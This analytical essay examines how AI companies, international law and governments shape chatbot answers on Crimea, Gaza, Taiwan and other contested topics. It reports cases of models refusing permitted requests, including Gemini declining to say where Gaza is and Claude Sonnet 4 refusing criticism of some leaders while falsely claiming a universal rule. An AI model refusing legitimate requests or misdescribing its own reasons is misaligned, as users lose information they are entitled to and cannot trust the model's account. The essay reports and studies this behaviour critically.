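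The rule is weaker than its title suggests because it is only a guideline. The red-line principles bar customization and localization from overriding anything above guideline level, which protects objectivity but not the willingness to discuss a topic. A local version of ChatGPT that declined to discuss Kashmir would not clearly cross this red line. OpenAI has a separate rule against steering users towards the model's own agenda, and it counts refusing to engage as steering. But OpenAI could reply that a restriction it imposed to satisfy a government was not the model's own agenda.

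The objectivity rule also complicates the newspaper comparison, because an editor accepts responsibility for having a stance, while OpenAI denies having one. OpenAI wants its models to represent significant views "without imposing an editorial stance" and describes an assistant's goal as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". Yet it still has to decide which sources are reliable, which views are significant and how much space to give each view. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* makes a similar complaint, calling it naive or disingenuous to imply that the "important context" of an answer can be separated from controversy. OpenAI would have a stronger claim to an editor's authority if it acknowledged that these are editorial decisions.

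### System messages

In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI pledges never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. The October 2025 text provides this protection through its red line on customization and localization.

If xAI had made and kept such a pledge, it could not have approved the line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The pledge might not have ruled out the July 2025 instruction to treat media viewpoints as biased, because a company that believes the media are biased may sincerely think this instruction makes its model more objective. The word "intentionally" makes the pledge depend on the company's motive, which outsiders can rarely establish.

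The pledge also mentions only system messages, but fine-tuning can bias a model without one. Filters may fall outside the rules too, since OpenAI says the Spec describes the model and "not the entire product", which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A filter like Bard's could block every question about Gaza even if the model behind it were objective.

OpenAI also makes a broader promise. It provides transparency "primarily through this Model Spec", and it commits to "further transparency" when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways, for instance through system messages or because of local law. It gives special weight to changes that could affect fundamental human rights. An adjustment to answers about an occupation or a massacre would surely qualify. But OpenAI does not define "significant", set a deadline or commit to publishing the new instruction itself, so it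 could meet the promise with one vague sentence a month later.

### Local law and localized versions

The red line on localization applies "except as it relates to legal compliance", so a country's law can override the objectivity rule in that country's version of ChatGPT. The exception does not distinguish a law against defamation from a law against calling a territory occupied. Another red line forbids using the models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". A law that required users to hear a false account of a war might fall under it, but OpenAI would have to decide whether it did.

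The exception at least covers only legal requirements. If a minister asks OpenAI for a gentler answer without a legal order, OpenAI's own rules do not permit it to make ChatGPT less objective. An advantage of written rules is that an employee who wants to refuse the minister can cite them.

OpenAI's localization policy of February 2026 is stricter in its wording. A local version of ChatGPT may sound different, but it must present the same facts in the same balance as any other version. If the law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT should tell the user in every affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It should also identify anything OpenAI has added.

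OpenAI promises to disclose when it omits information for legal reasons, which is a stronger promise than the Spec's "further transparency". If a country bans statements that question its border, for example, ChatGPT could answer a question about the border and add that it had removed information on the territory's legal status to comply with local law. Such a notice, which Bard's users did not get, would let the user know to look elsewhere.

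The promise works less well for changes of wording. If a law requires "reunified" instead of "annexed" and OpenAI complies, it hasn't clearly added or removed information, but it has changed the answer to the legal question. The two parts of the policy also conflict. The policy says localization cannot change the balance of facts, but removing a fact that supports one side does change it, even if a label discloses the removal.

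OpenAI's pilot in Estonia may test these limits early. The company is working on a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates the local curriculum. Local examples and teaching methods fit the policy easily. But a history curriculum usually includes a national account of past wars, and Estonia borders Russia, so its account of who occupied whom could affect the balance of facts.

### Anthropic, xAI and Google

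Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, and thinks the October 2026 revision may have widened the difference. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 does include some guidance on politics. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues, but it should avoid false balance.

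This is close in substance to OpenAI's objectivity rule. The emphasis on character may work better in a war that raises questions nobody foresaw, because the model doesn't need a rule for each of them. It also makes the model's answers harder to criticise, because it is harder to show that a model lacked good judgement than that it broke a rule.

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which contain political rules such as the request for sources that represent all parties. Publishing the instructions themselves is in one way more open than publishing a statement of intent. But those instructions are easy to replace, as xAI's reversals in July 2025 showed. Google announced its limits on election questions but, as far as the reports show, not those on questions about Palestine.

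War appears in OpenAI's rules mostly as something that models must not assist. Under its red lines, OpenAI will not let its models facilitate harms such as war crimes and genocide. None of the worked examples under the rules on objectivity and controversial topics in the October 2025 Spec deals with a current war or a disputed border. They cover taxes, affirmative action, dog adoption and Stalin's leadership. The closest example, on Tiananmen Square, concerns censorship of a past event.

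### The company as author and judge

The most obvious objection to this view is that the company writes, interprets and amends the rules, then judges whether it has followed them. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Spec. Research, safety, legal, communications and global affairs staff contribute, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. This makes it harder for one person to slip in a rule, as someone did at xAI. OpenAI also collects public comments and runs consultations, but only its own employees vote on the final text.

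OpenAI replies that publication is itself a constraint, and some evidence supports this. The company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions of the Spec with dates and short descriptions. When OpenAI published the October 2026 version, Mowshowitz produced a detailed comparison within five days. He objected that OpenAI had used the phrase "deleting style guidance" for the removal of passages on loving humanity and being curious, which he considered substantive. OpenAI has also released the tests it uses to check its models against the Spec, so outsiders don't have to rely entirely on the company's own results.

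But Mowshowitz could only complain, and OpenAI had no duty to answer him. An explicit change can still be a bad one. OpenAI could delete the objectivity rule tomorrow, announce it on its website, and still satisfy its own account of how published rules constrain it. Some relevant changes also get little explanation. In its August 2026 release note, OpenAI said it had clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", but it gave no reason and left readers to look up the new wording in the Spec. The change affects every user who asks why one side in a war committed an atrocity that it may not have committed.

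OpenAI defends evolving rules by comparing the Spec to a written constitution. It argues that a constitution can't anticipate every case, so governments also need case law, the rulings on particular disputes that guide later ones. The Spec is supposed to serve as a statement of principles, a public framework and a process for change.

This comparison is right about the need for rulings but leaves out most of what makes case law legitimate. Judges usually don't work for the party whose conduct they review. They hear both sides and publish their reasons. A Ukrainian who objects to ChatGPT's answer about Donetsk can send feedback, but she gets no hearing and has no right to a reasoned decision. OpenAI also concedes that the public version of the Spec may not include every detail, so some of its "case law" may be unavailable to the people it affects. In Daniels and Sabin's terms, the Spec does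 a lot for publicity and offers some opportunity for revision, but it provides no real appeal or outside enforcement.

A more modest reply is that newspapers judge themselves too. Many publish their own corrections, and people still consider them legitimate. The comparison is only partly fair, because everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same page, which a rival can quote and a historian can find years later. ChatGPT's answers appear in private conversations and vary between users, so they get much less of the outside scrutiny that keeps editors careful.

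### "Occupied" or "disputed"

General rules may not settle the question that started the argument, which is whether ChatGPT should call the West Bank "occupied" or "disputed". Under the objectivity rule, the model should avoid subjective terms. One employee might consider "occupied" subjective because Israel's government contests it, while another might consider it a defined legal term and "disputed" the evasive choice. Both could claim to be following the Spec, which has separate instructions for factual questions, moral questions and personal preferences, but none for questions of legal status.

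OpenAI's instruction to give each view attention according to its acceptance and evidence is just as open to interpretation, because it does not specify whose acceptance counts. Russia's claim to Crimea is widely accepted in Russia but has little support elsewhere, so how much attention it should get depends on whether acceptance is measured in the user's country, across the world's population or among governments.

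This is a defect by OpenAI's own standard, which calls for rules precise enough that two readers would agree whether an answer to a realistic question clearly follows or breaks them, and for examples that take a clear position on hard conflicts. Yet OpenAI's examples of avoiding false neutrality include whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes the examples added in October 2026, saying that many have answers so obvious that readers learn nothing from them about difficult cases.

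OpenAI could also resolve the ambiguity in a troubling way, by choosing whichever word causes it fewer problems in an important market. It writes that when it is unclear how the Spec applies, the goals in its preamble should help. These are to empower developers and users, prevent serious harm, and maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. The last goal might justify that choice. OpenAI promises elsewhere to optimize answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue, so it may never reason this way. But a critic who suspected that it had could cite OpenAI's own text as support.

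Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, doubts that objectivity is coherent enough to be useful. He proposes that a model give the answer that as many people as possible on each side consider fair to their perspective, with equal approval from both sides. Someone outside the company could measure that approval. This standard works better for choosing between "occupied" and "disputed" than for questions about events, because people who deny a massacre will not approve of an accurate description of it.

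Defenders of company authority have a better answer, which follows from OpenAI's comparison with case law. The company could publish a stance policy, a written rule on how its model should answer a named question and why. A policy on the West Bank might specify when to write "occupied", which findings support the word and how to mention Israel's objection. People would still argue, but about a definite decision. The Spec's detail on other subjects shows that OpenAI can write such rules. It may prefer not to, since a published sentence about the West Bank would immediately anger somebody.

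### Whether users can leave

Users can punish a company for changing its answers only if they notice the change. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a war usually doesn't already know what happened, so they will struggle to tell that an answer has changed, let alone why. Published rules help a little, because a careful user can compare an answer with them, but few people will read a document of nearly 200 pages before asking about Gaza.

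Supporters of this view reply that most users don't have to check, because journalists, researchers and rival companies can do it for them. This has worked for crude changes, such as Grok's line about Musk and Trump. It works less well for subtle changes, particularly when the company replaces the model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than six months after researchers recorded an unexplained rise in its refusals on pages about Israel.

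Even well-informed users might not reward accuracy. Someone with strong views on Gaza may prefer the chatbot that agrees with them, and a company that loses those users for giving a fair answer will have a commercial reason to change the answer. Competition would then produce a partisan chatbot for each side. OpenAI's ban on guessing what users want to hear is meant to prevent this, but competition, which is supposed to keep the company honest, would in this case give it a reason to drop the ban.

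Leaving also does nothing for people who are not customers. A resident of Crimea has a stake in what ChatGPT tells millions of others about her home, whether or not she uses it, and cancelling a subscription would not change the answers they get. Newspapers have the same problem, but someone a newspaper defames can at least sue. Courts usually would not recognize a false statement about who owns a region as an injury to any particular person.

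The argument from speed holds up better against these objections, but it justifies only a company's immediate response. A company may have to correct an answer about last night's strike before anyone else can review it. A month later, when the emergency has passed and there is time to publish the reason and hear from people who disagree, the need for speed no longer justifies giving the company the final decision. Bard's refusals began within weeks of Hamas's attack, when caution was easy to defend, but the following year Gemini was still refusing to say where Gaza is.

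## The view that international law should settle the wording

OpenAI's rules leave open whether ChatGPT should call the West Bank "occupied" or "disputed", but the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held in a 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building that the territory was occupied. In a second opinion, in July 2024, the Court held that Israel's continued presence there was unlawful. Israel rejects both opinions, and neither is binding. Supporters of a law-based approach would still have an AI company use "occupied", cite the opinions and report Israel's objection.

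This view is attractive because neither the company nor a government at war chooses the wording. OpenAI could lose customers over how it describes the West Bank, a pressure the Court's judges don't face. The Court also publishes its reasoning and the dissents, so anyone can check whether a chatbot has summarized them properly. In Daniels and Sabin's terms, a company gets relevant reasons that the Court has already made public. The company can also tie changes in its answers to new findings, which are dated, rather than to phone calls from ministers.

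Some newsrooms already write this way. BBC reports routinely add that Israeli settlements are illegal under international law and that Israel disputes this. Legal standards have also changed maps. Beketova, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the International Olympic Committee apologized in 2021 for a map that separated Crimea from Ukraine, and a French broadcaster made a similar mistake the next year. Publishers usually corrected such maps after Ukrainian diplomats protested, without a court order. A people without an embassy might have had less success in getting corrections.

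Newsrooms don't always follow international law when choosing their wording. In 2014 the Associated Press stopped writing "Ukraine" in the datelines of stories from Crimea, because Ukraine no longer controlled the peninsula.

### Crimea's legal status

Russian troops took control of Crimea in late February 2014. On 16 March the new authorities held a referendum on joining Russia, and Russia annexed the peninsula two days later. Russia had vetoed a Security Council resolution against the referendum, so Ukraine turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

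On 27 March the Assembly adopted resolution 68/262 by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, including China and India. Another 24 members did not vote. The Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity within its internationally recognized borders and declared that the referendum had "no validity" and could not change Crimea's status. It also called on states and international organizations not to recognize any change.

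The resolution received a hundred votes, just over half of the UN's membership, and is not binding. But Ukraine's legal claim depends on an older rule, not on the vote. That rule, which the Assembly restated in 1970, is that a state cannot lawfully acquire territory by force. Russia replies that Crimeans exercised their right to self-determination, and it cites Kosovo, whose declaration of independence the ICJ found lawful in 2010. That opinion covered only the declaration, not whether a state may annex a region that its own troops have just seized.

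No court has directly decided who is sovereign over Crimea. In 2020 a tribunal hearing a dispute over the surrounding waters held that it had no jurisdiction to decide the question. An answer based on law would therefore have to cite the rule against conquest and the Assembly's resolution rather than a judgment.

Chatbots can already write such answers. *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* records that in 2023 ChatGPT cited the Assembly's resolutions and stated that Ukraine has the right to sovereignty under international law. But when two research groups questioned open models, some recognized Crimea as Ukrainian and others avoided a direct answer, according to Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine*.

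### The audit of "Russian Crimea"

AI's clearest departure from the Assembly's position is in maps. The engineer Dobrovolsky traced the problem to the Natural Earth database, which lists Russia as Crimea's sovereign even though an adjacent line contains UA-43, the international code for Crimea as a region of Ukraine. The four most popular map packages that use this data get more than 20 million downloads a week. When Dobrovolsky asked two AI coding tools simply to make a dashboard, both assigned Crimea to Russia and counted its residents in Russian statistics. He also points to a map that Anthropic published with a study of what people want from AI, which does not show Crimea as part of Ukraine.

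Natural Earth draws borders by de facto control, and National Geographic has a similar policy. A map of who controls what is useful to a traveller or an aid agency, but it is hard to keep current. zverok.space's *The problem of county borders in Natural Earth dataset* (2024), a blog post, points out that the data dated from May 2022 and did not show Mariupol as Russian, although Russia controlled that city too. Showing only one of the two places as Russian fits neither a rule of control, which would include both, nor a rule of law, which would include neither. Natural Earth also offers versions drawn from particular governments' points of view, including Ukraine's, but a programmer has to know to ask for one.

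Dobrovolsky's claim about training text warrants more caution. He searched C4, a collection of web pages that Google assembled and developers have used to train many models. He found that almost 900,000 (2.61%) of 34.1 million documents mentioning Crimea placed it in Russia. Around 95% of these came from ordinary sites such as hotel listings, university registers and weather forecasts, which sanctions on Russian state media don't cover.

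This appeared in an opinion article based on a study, *Digital Annexation* (2026), and Dobrovolsky has released some of the data. His program searched for 90 fixed signals, such as place names and phrases. It also found about 1.27 million documents that presented Crimea as Ukrainian, which the article doesn't mention. So the collection contains more text on Ukraine's side than on Russia's, and most of the documents contain no signals for either side. About 30 million of the documents are in Russian. Among the English ones, only 1.26% placed Crimea in Russia.

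Even that share is probably too high as a measure of support for Russia's claim. For *crimea sovereignty validation* (2026), two reviewers checked 300 of the documents and judged about 94% of the classifications correct. But in the published sample, a reviewer accepted the classification of a biography of a pianist born in "the Russian Crimea" in 1909, when the peninsula belonged to the Russian Empire. In another passage whose classification was accepted, the writer warns that history cannot be used to prove that Crimea is Russian.

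The academic part of the audit, *crimea sovereignty academic* (2026), is more careful. Dobrovolsky searched 91,670 papers that mention Crimea and confirmed by hand that 1,581 treat it as Russian. Western or international publishers issued 161 of them. Most are about subjects like viticulture, ecology and medicine, and the Russian label usually comes from an institution's address. A model could learn the label from such papers even if nobody intended them as propaganda.

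The map error clearly comes from software copying the file. The effect of the training text is less certain, because counting documents cannot show that removing them would change a model's answers. Dobrovolsky nevertheless wants AI companies to filter that text, and wants compliance with international law "strictly enforced" for them, academic publishers and the volunteers who maintain map data.

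Resolution 68/262 doesn't support a demand that broad. The Assembly asked states and international organizations, not companies, to withhold recognition, and it didn't ask them to delete evidence of Russian rule. Removing addresses such as "Simferopol, Russian Federation" from a model's training data would also remove information about life in Crimea under that rule. Correcting the map data is easier to defend. Natural Earth could record "Russia" in a field for control and "Ukraine" in the field for sovereignty, so that programmers would know which of the two their maps showed.

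Ukrainians also have a legal reason to care about maps. The lawyer Kateryna Busol, whom CEPA quotes, cites an ICJ case in which Thailand lost a temple to Cambodia partly because it had not objected to a map. However, the judges relied on Thailand's own conduct, so Russia could not win Crimea in the same way through a chatbot's map.

### "Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?"

Crimea's legal status has barely changed since 2014, whereas the findings on Gaza have changed several times while people were asking about them. The 1948 Genocide Convention also defines genocide strictly, as killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. A high death toll is not enough, and an army can commit terrible war crimes without committing genocide.

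South Africa brought a case against Israel at the ICJ in December 2023. On 26 January 2024 the court ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocidal acts and enable humanitarian aid. A provisional order like this protects the disputed rights until the judges decide the case. Before issuing one, the judges must find that those rights are plausible and at urgent risk of irreparable harm.

The Court found that "at least some of the rights claimed by South Africa" were plausible, including the right of Palestinians in Gaza to be protected from genocide. Many people misread this as a finding that it was "plausible" that Israel was committing genocide. Joan Donoghue, the Court's president at the time, corrected the misreading in a BBC interview that April. *South Africa submits dossier to the ICJ on Israel’s non-compliance* (2026), from South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, also uses the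 narrower wording, describing a "real and imminent risk" to those rights.

The distinction between rights and facts is less sharp than this suggests, because the judges reviewed casualty figures and statements by Israeli officials before ruling. A chatbot that wrote "the Court found genocide plausible" would still be wrong. Grok's more guarded answer of August 2025 was more accurate, but it applied "plausible" to the risk rather than to the rights.

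In September 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on the Palestinian territories and Israel concluded that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, with genocidal intent. The commission's three members, appointed by the Human Rights Council, used a standard of "reasonable grounds", lower than the ICJ's. Israel rejected the report. Once the report was out, a chatbot could no longer truthfully tell users that no UN body had found genocide, but it would also have been false to say that "the UN has ruled that it is genocide".

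The ICJ had not given a final ruling when Xinhua published *South Africa submits dossier to ICJ over Israel's non-compliance with provisional measures* in August 2026. The table gives illustrative answers for three dates.

| Date | A law-based answer | What the company would have to remove |
|---|---|---|
| End of January 2024 | No court has decided. South Africa accuses Israel of genocide at the ICJ, and Israel denies it. On 26 January the Court found a real and imminent risk to Palestinians' right to be protected from genocide and ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts. | Any statement that the Court has taken no action |
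| End of September 2025 | The ICJ has issued three provisional orders but has not decided. On 16 September a UN commission of inquiry, which is not a court, concluded that Israel had committed genocide. Israel rejects this. | Any statement that no UN body has found genocide |
| December 2026 | The ICJ has still not decided, and written arguments will continue until May 2029. The commission reached its conclusion in September 2025. Israel denies genocide and disputes the Court's jurisdiction. | Any suggestion that the commission's 2025 finding covers events in 2026 |

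The account of the January 2024 order should mean the same thing in every version, because later events can't change what the judges decided. Every version should also keep the definition of genocide and the fact that Israel denies the accusation. Death tolls should change when the evidence does, but not because of a legal finding.

### The Myanmar judgment

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Mann (2026) notes in *After Myanmar* that the Court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide, as opposed to failing to prevent or punish it. Any chatbot still telling users that evening that the Court had not decided was out of date. A company that changed the answer would have had an obvious, public reason. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to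 AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). An answer should report that objection without suggesting that the Court has yet to decide.

The ruling's effect on Israel is a separate question, and a company could easily overstate or understate it. Legal experts in The Straits Times' *Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel* (2026) said the ruling established that genocidal intent can coexist with a military objective. That would weaken Israel's argument that its target is Hamas. Mann agrees that the case against Israel is now considerably stronger legally, but suspects that the judges may become more cautious for political reasons. In *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), Cohen and Shany criticize the Court's new approach for making genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

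A model could report these lawyers' forecasts and criticisms to a user who asked how South Africa's case is likely to go. But they don't establish whether Israel is committing genocide, and they don't change the table's entry for December 2026.

### Delay, rank and rejection

The judgment on Myanmar came seven years after The Gambia filed the case and nine years after the army's crackdown. Until then, a chatbot that waited for the Court could have told a Rohingya refugee only that the matter was undecided. Users may take "no court has ruled" to mean that the evidence is weak, when the judges may just not have finished.

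The parties also influence the timetable. The South African Presidency's *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026* gives November 2027 as the deadline for South Africa's reply and May 2029 for Israel's rejoinder. According to JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa's genocide case*, South Africa had asked for more time, while Israel argued that a second round of pleadings was unnecessary. The Citizen reports South Africa's complaint that Israel raised its objection to jurisdiction late. If the judges accepted that objection, they would never rule on whether Israel committed genocide. A chatbot would then have to explain that the Court had dismissed the case without clearing Israel, which partisans on one side would prefer it to omit.

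Until the Court rules, other bodies still issue findings and statements, which differ greatly in authority. An ICJ judgment binds the states in the case. A provisional order also binds them but leaves the main question open. Advisory opinions and commission reports bind nobody. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister in November 2024 over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity, but not genocide. Amnesty International, an advocacy group, refers to Israel's "genocide" as an established fact, as in the statement that allAfrica's *Israel/OPT* (2026) reproduces. Amnesty may be right, but a company that relied on its statements would no longer be following a court.

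The bodies with the most members are also the most political. Governments vote in the General Assembly with their alliances and trade in mind, and they change their votes. The United States supported Ukraine on Crimea in 2014, but in February 2025 it voted against a resolution that condemned Russia's invasion and reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity. The same year, President Trump spoke of recognizing Crimea as Russian. Sabanadze (2025), in *Trump's proposal to recognize Crimea as Russian would set a dangerous precedent*, warned that this would encourage other states with territorial ambitions, notably China. If the United States did recognize Crimea as Russian, chatbots should report it, but the recognition would not make the annexation lawful.

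The Security Council is no better a standard, because each of its five permanent members can veto a finding against itself. Powerful states also reject rulings from bodies they can't veto, as China did in 2016 when an arbitral tribunal ruled against its claims in the South China Sea. If a company dropped every finding that a major state rejected, it would apply international law mainly to weak states.

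The law also doesn't settle many of the questions people ask about wars. A court can decide whether an army intended to destroy a group, because that intent is part of the crime of genocide. It has no reason to decide why Putin wanted Crimea, or how much of the blame for a war belongs to each government. Chupilkin's test includes the statement that internationally recognized borders give Ukraine a legitimate claim to Crimea, which the law supports. It also includes the statement that a fair peace should require Russia to accept Ukrainian sovereignty there. Someone could accept the first statement and still think Ukraine should give up the peninsula to end the war.

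### Naming the body and the date

Defenders of this approach reply to most of these objections with a drafting rule that any answer using a contested legal word must name the body that applied it and give the date. The model can then report the commission's conclusion as the commission's before the ICJ rules, and it can describe an Assembly vote as a vote rather than a judgment. A reader who distrusts the Human Rights Council can discount its commission's finding, and someone reading the answer a year later can see how old the finding is.

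The rule would have caught some of the errors described above. For example, Grok's first answers about Gaza cited the ICJ to support the claim that Israel was committing genocide. Anyone required to write down what the Court decided, and when, would have found that it had made no such ruling.

Attribution can also mislead. "Amnesty and the ICJ have both criticized Israel" makes an advocacy group and a court sound equivalent, so the answer should state what kind of body each is and whether its decision is binding. Attribution can also make an established event sound like an opinion. Once investigators have strong evidence of who fired a missile, the model should state it as fact. Not every answer has room for a legal history. Someone who asks about the weather in Yalta doesn't need to read about resolution 68/262, and the answer can say "Yalta, Crimea" to avoid naming a country.

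A map has even less room for explanation. It can show control and sovereignty with different shading and a dated note, but many Ukrainians object even to a dotted line. The publisher of a German atlas told the BBC that it recognized five Ukrainian regions as part of Ukraine and had used dotted lines only for "de facto conflict zones". Critics thought the lines gave weight to Russia's claims.

The larger difficulty is that someone still has to choose which findings an answer includes. A company could try to please Israel by mentioning only that the ICJ has not ruled, or Israel's critics by mentioning only the commission, and either answer would be accurate and properly attributed. A company could limit this freedom by publishing a ranking of bodies in advance and applying it to every conflict, including those in which its own government is a party.

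Nothing in international law obliges an AI company to use the wording of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The court hears disputes between states, so a Palestinian or an Israeli who thought that ChatGPT had misreported a ruling could not take OpenAI there. Only a national government could force a company to use the court's wording.

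## The view that governments may set the answers, and what they have demanded

Governments usually use their power over companies to promote their own wording rather than the ICJ's. Defenders of this power argue that deciding where a country's borders run is one of a state's most basic jobs, and that a company in California has no obvious claim to do it instead.

States already regulate what people publish about wars and territory. Germany punishes Holocaust denial. In India, publishing a map of the country that departs from the official one can lead to up to six months in prison. States also need a settled position for their own documents. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that only the president can decide which state the United States recognizes as sovereign over a territory, so Congress could not make the State Department put "Israel" in the passports of Americans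 born in Jerusalem. A defender of government authority might argue that if even Congress may not decide this question for a passport, Google should not decide it for millions of people.

Elected governments also answer to voters. Indians can vote out a government whose Kashmir policy they dislike, but they have no vote on who runs Google. They also have historical reasons to distrust outsiders who settle borders. The British lawyer who drew the border between India and Pakistan in 1947 had never been to India before and did the work in about five weeks.

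This argument justifies less authority than governments have claimed. It supports giving a state some authority over what people inside its borders hear, and it is weak when applied to China and Russia, where voters cannot remove the government.

### Law, threats, purchases and ownership

Governments have put pressure on AI companies in four ways. They pass laws that forbid or require certain content, officials complain or threaten without issuing an order, and agencies attach conditions to what they buy. Some governments also run a chatbot or own the company behind one, so they need nobody's consent to change its answers.

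A company's options for resisting government pressure depend on the form the pressure takes. It can challenge a law in court, at least where the courts are independent. It can turn down a contract and lose only the revenue. But if a minister makes a demand by phone, the company has nothing to appeal, and both sides can deny that the call took place.

### Apple's two maps of Crimea

The best-known precedent for answers that differ by country is Apple's labeling of Crimea. In November 2019, Apple's Maps and Weather apps began showing Crimea as part of Russia to users in Russia. For users elsewhere, the apps showed it as belonging to no country, as Newcomb reported in *Apple Now Recognizes Crimea as Part of Russia in Its Apps* (2019). The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, announced that Apple had corrected an "inaccuracy" after months of lobbying. Ukraine's foreign minister protested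 on Twitter and advised Apple to stick to technology and entertainment.

Apple defended the change by saying that Russian law required it. In a statement quoted by Newcomb (2019), in *Apple’s Crimea Map Switch Opens Up Bigger Issue of ‘Being Played’*, it said that it also considers international and US law before labelling a place. Google told Newcomb that its local maps also follow local law on names and borders. Google Maps, for example, has shown Kashmir's outer border as a solid line to users in India and a dotted line to users elsewhere. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Apple labelled Crimea as Ukrainian for users outside Russia.

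Splitting the map let Apple obey Russia without imposing Russia's claim on everyone, but two people could then look up the same city and get contradictory answers. Neither of Newcomb's articles mentions a notice telling Russian users that others saw something different. The split also fails in Crimea, where it matters most, because a company must decide whether someone in Simferopol, the capital, is in Russia before it can choose which version to show them.

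OpenAI could make the same split in ChatGPT under its exception for legal compliance.

### China's test questions

China has the most detailed rules. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites separatism or undermines national unity, so the only acceptable position on Taiwan is that it is part of China. Chinese law requires checks before release. After release, a provider that finds forbidden content must stop the output, take steps such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities.

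A technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical requirements for these duties. Each provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to split the country, plus at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history and geography, so a company can't pass by refusing everything about China. A model will need an acceptable answer to many questions about Taiwan. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

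Beijing publishes these rules, whereas Google published none for Bard's block on questions about Israel and Palestine. But the companies' lists of questions are mostly secret, and a provider is unlikely to beat the regulator in court. The only reason for the rule is that the government claims Taiwan, whose people elect a different government and have no say in the rule.

DeepSeek's answers fit the rules. When the Guardian asked the chatbot about Taiwan in January 2025, it said the island had been part of China since ancient times. Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek refused almost a third of pages on topics sensitive in China. This evidence doesn't show how much the law affects the answers, because Chinese state media also make up much of the Chinese text that models learn from.

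That text affects models outside Chinese jurisdiction. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives an example from Waight and colleagues' work. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots.

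### Models that refuse to criticize some leaders

The AP report was mainly about a different test, which looked for restrictions that reach people outside the countries that impose them. For this test, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions and gets its money from a Meta-funded trust, put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), compares five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

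For each place, the researchers asked about a named leader, an office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. They repeated every request five times, in English and from an Australian internet address, and collected 13,524 responses.

Two of the requests asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models and places, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. This estimate is rough because the sample had only ten places, and the plausible range is from under 3 to 27.

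Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it declined to write one against Turkey's president, it wrongly wrote that its rule applied to any political figure, "regardless of country". Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia.

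Companies can avoid this gap. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for criticism, and GPT-5.2 refused 23% for the permissive places and 24% for the restrictive ones. The gap was also absent when the researchers asked for a yes-or-no opinion on a leader or government, which the models refused to give 41% of the time for both groups.

Taiwan didn't fit the pattern. It strongly protects speech, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests to criticize its authorities, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive places. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 47.5% and 7.5%. No Taiwanese law explains this, so the models may have learned to treat Taiwan itself as a dangerous subject.

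The Board's Taiwan figures for some other models contradict its text. The text says that Gemini 3 Flash never refused, but the figures give it a refusal rate of 25%. The averages fit if the labels on the Gemini and DeepSeek rows were swapped. In that case, DeepSeek-V3 refused 25% of requests to criticize Taiwan's authorities, compared with under 3% for the other permissive places.

When models did give opinions, DeepSeek's also stood out for favouring China's authorities. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about them were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's. Only 2% of R1's opinions about Turkey's authorities were favourable, so it does not favour every government. The Board ran both models through Google's cloud with the extra content filters switched off, which suggests that the preference is in the weights. If so, a company in Brazil or Kenya that builds a product on either model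 also gets the preference.

The Oversight Board could not determine why the models behaved this way. The models may have picked up caution from their training text, or learned during safety training that protest in Saudi Arabia is dangerous. Risk came up in 57% of the answers that advised against protesting in the restrictive places, compared with 12% of those for the permissive places. Risk is a fair concern for a flyer that someone might carry in Riyadh, but it hardly applies to a limerick written in Brisbane.

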